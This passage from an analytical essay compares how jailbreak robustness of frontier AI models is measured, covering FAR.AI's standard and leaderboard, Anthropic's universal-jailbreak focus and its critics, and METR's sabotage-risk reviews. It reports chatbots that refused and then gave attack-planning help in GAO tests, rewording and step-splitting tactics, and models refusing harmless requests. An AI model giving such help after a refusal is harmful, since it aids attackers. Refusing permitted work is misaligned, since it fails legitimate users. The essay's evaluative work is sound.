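A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Failing is more informative, since it means the developer hasn't fixed a weakness that others have. Giving failure more weight is sensible, because a search that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists.

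The drawback is that the floor is based on common industry practice, so developers could all meet it even if they all had weak safeguards. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve, but even then it will show only whether a company has fallen behind, not whether the leading companies have done enough.

FAR.AI also argues, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that someone who meets a refusal will probably try other models, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. Suppose that, of four equally capable models, three cost $14,000 each to jailbreak and the fourth costs $58. An attacker who knows this pays $58, however hard the other three are to jailbreak. The argument is weaker if the fourth model is much less capable, because it then gives the attacker less help.

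Anthropic's severity scale applies the same fact differently, scoring a jailbreak lower if a competitor's model already gives the same help. That is a reasonable way to judge one more jailbreak, but FAR.AI argues that governments should strengthen the safeguards of the weakest model. It suggests that they require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models to test most closely, and refer to it in international agreements.

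FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives a reason to look for universal jailbreaks in particular: people with little skill can reuse one fixed string of text on many questions.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit, since FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate. But each jailbreak FAR.AI counted got detailed answers to at least three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous subject, so these jailbreaks are hard to dismiss as minor.

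### Reviewers who want a different measure

Mowshowitz is the most direct critic of the standard. In his thezvi post about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, he says he has long had issues with the company's focus on "universal" jailbreaks. He agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single interaction, but thinks one interaction could still provide substantial uplift because an attacker may have only one or a few bottlenecks.

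Anthropic argued that a single interaction is unlikely to help an attacker much because its models have poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes the attacker needs help with strategy, when they could instead need a missing fact or technique. Like the bottleneck objection in general, his reply is more convincing when the attacker is a specialist than when they are a novice.

Anthropic had partly conceded the point in its May 2025 safeguards report. It wrote that it didn't read the ASL-3 standard as requiring strong assurance against threats it considered less likely, but that it was uncertain which threats those were. The disagreement is therefore about how likely short attacks are, which neither side has measured.

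Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the August report leaves hacking out of its main threat models, which avoids the hardest cases for the standard.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used a different test. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), GAO staff ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using two scenarios. All four chatbots first refused, then gave information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack.

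A test like this is closer to what a real attacker wants than a list of separate questions, and it would catch a narrow jailbreak that was enough for one plan. But two scenarios can't show whether the same approach would work across a whole subject. GAO's results are therefore consistent with a developer's finding that its model has no universal jailbreak, though they show why that finding shouldn't reassure the public very much.

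Two organisations that compare models publish other measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons. This figure is useful for comparing the 54 models Gray Swan has tested this way, but because it is an average over attempts, it can hide one method that nearly always works.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and for answering harmless ones. Tests for universal jailbreaks don't measure whether a model answers harmless requests, so a model that refused every question about biology would pass and still be useless to a biologist. Developers usually report refusals of harmless requests separately, so readers have to combine the two results themselves.

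### Who has seen the confidential evidence?

Judging Anthropic's choice properly would require access to its detailed threat models, test questions and repair times. METR has had this kind of access, but on other subjects:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The review concerns whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might themselves take harmful actions.
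- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6.
- In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, again using non-public material. The section covers the risk that models could automate research and development.

None of these three reviews judges whether universal jailbreaks are the right thing to measure. They are evidence that Anthropic will show outsiders confidential material, but not that outsiders have approved its safeguards against biological weapons.

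McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, including how the results affected the developer's decisions. Several of them work at METR, SecureBio and GovAI. Their standard would help readers judge whether a model needs strong safeguards, but even well-reported tests of abilities provide little evidence of how hard those safeguards are to jailbreak.

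SecureBio has also written about one of Anthropic's Risk Reports and described how an outside assessor could publish conclusions after seeing all the non-public data and asking follow-up questions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has rules for selecting external reviewers and giving them access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so. Mowshowitz, who worked from the public version, said he would request a review next time if he were in the Trust's place.

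The two groups that have done most to develop the measure are somewhat independent of the companies. AISI is a government body, and FAR.AI is a nonprofit, though FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release and so works with some of the companies it ranks. FAR.AI's leaderboard used the same access that paying customers have. This makes the results easier to repeat, but they don't measure how quickly a company repairs its safeguards.

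Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS wrote in August 2026 that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's approach, which relies on quick repair and therefore on people reporting jailbreaks. Since July, Anthropic has accepted reports of possible hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne. It also asked for criticism of its severity scale and acknowledged that no agreed framework existed.

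### What does official guidance require?

Official guidance recommends robust safeguards but lets developers choose how to measure robustness. The draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, sets out practices for identifying, measuring and managing the risk as a whole, including both its technical and social aspects. It is mainly for the companies that first develop a model.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Neither tactic requires a universal jailbreak, so the problem they describe is broader than the one developers test for. They recommend several layers of protection, since any one layer can fail.

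The closest thing to a rule on jailbreaks is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to make their safeguards able to withstand deliberate attacks, and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. But it doesn't specify how many hours an attack should take, what it should cost or how many questions it must cover. Signatories can therefore decide for themselves whether to count universal jailbreaks, single harmful answers or something else.
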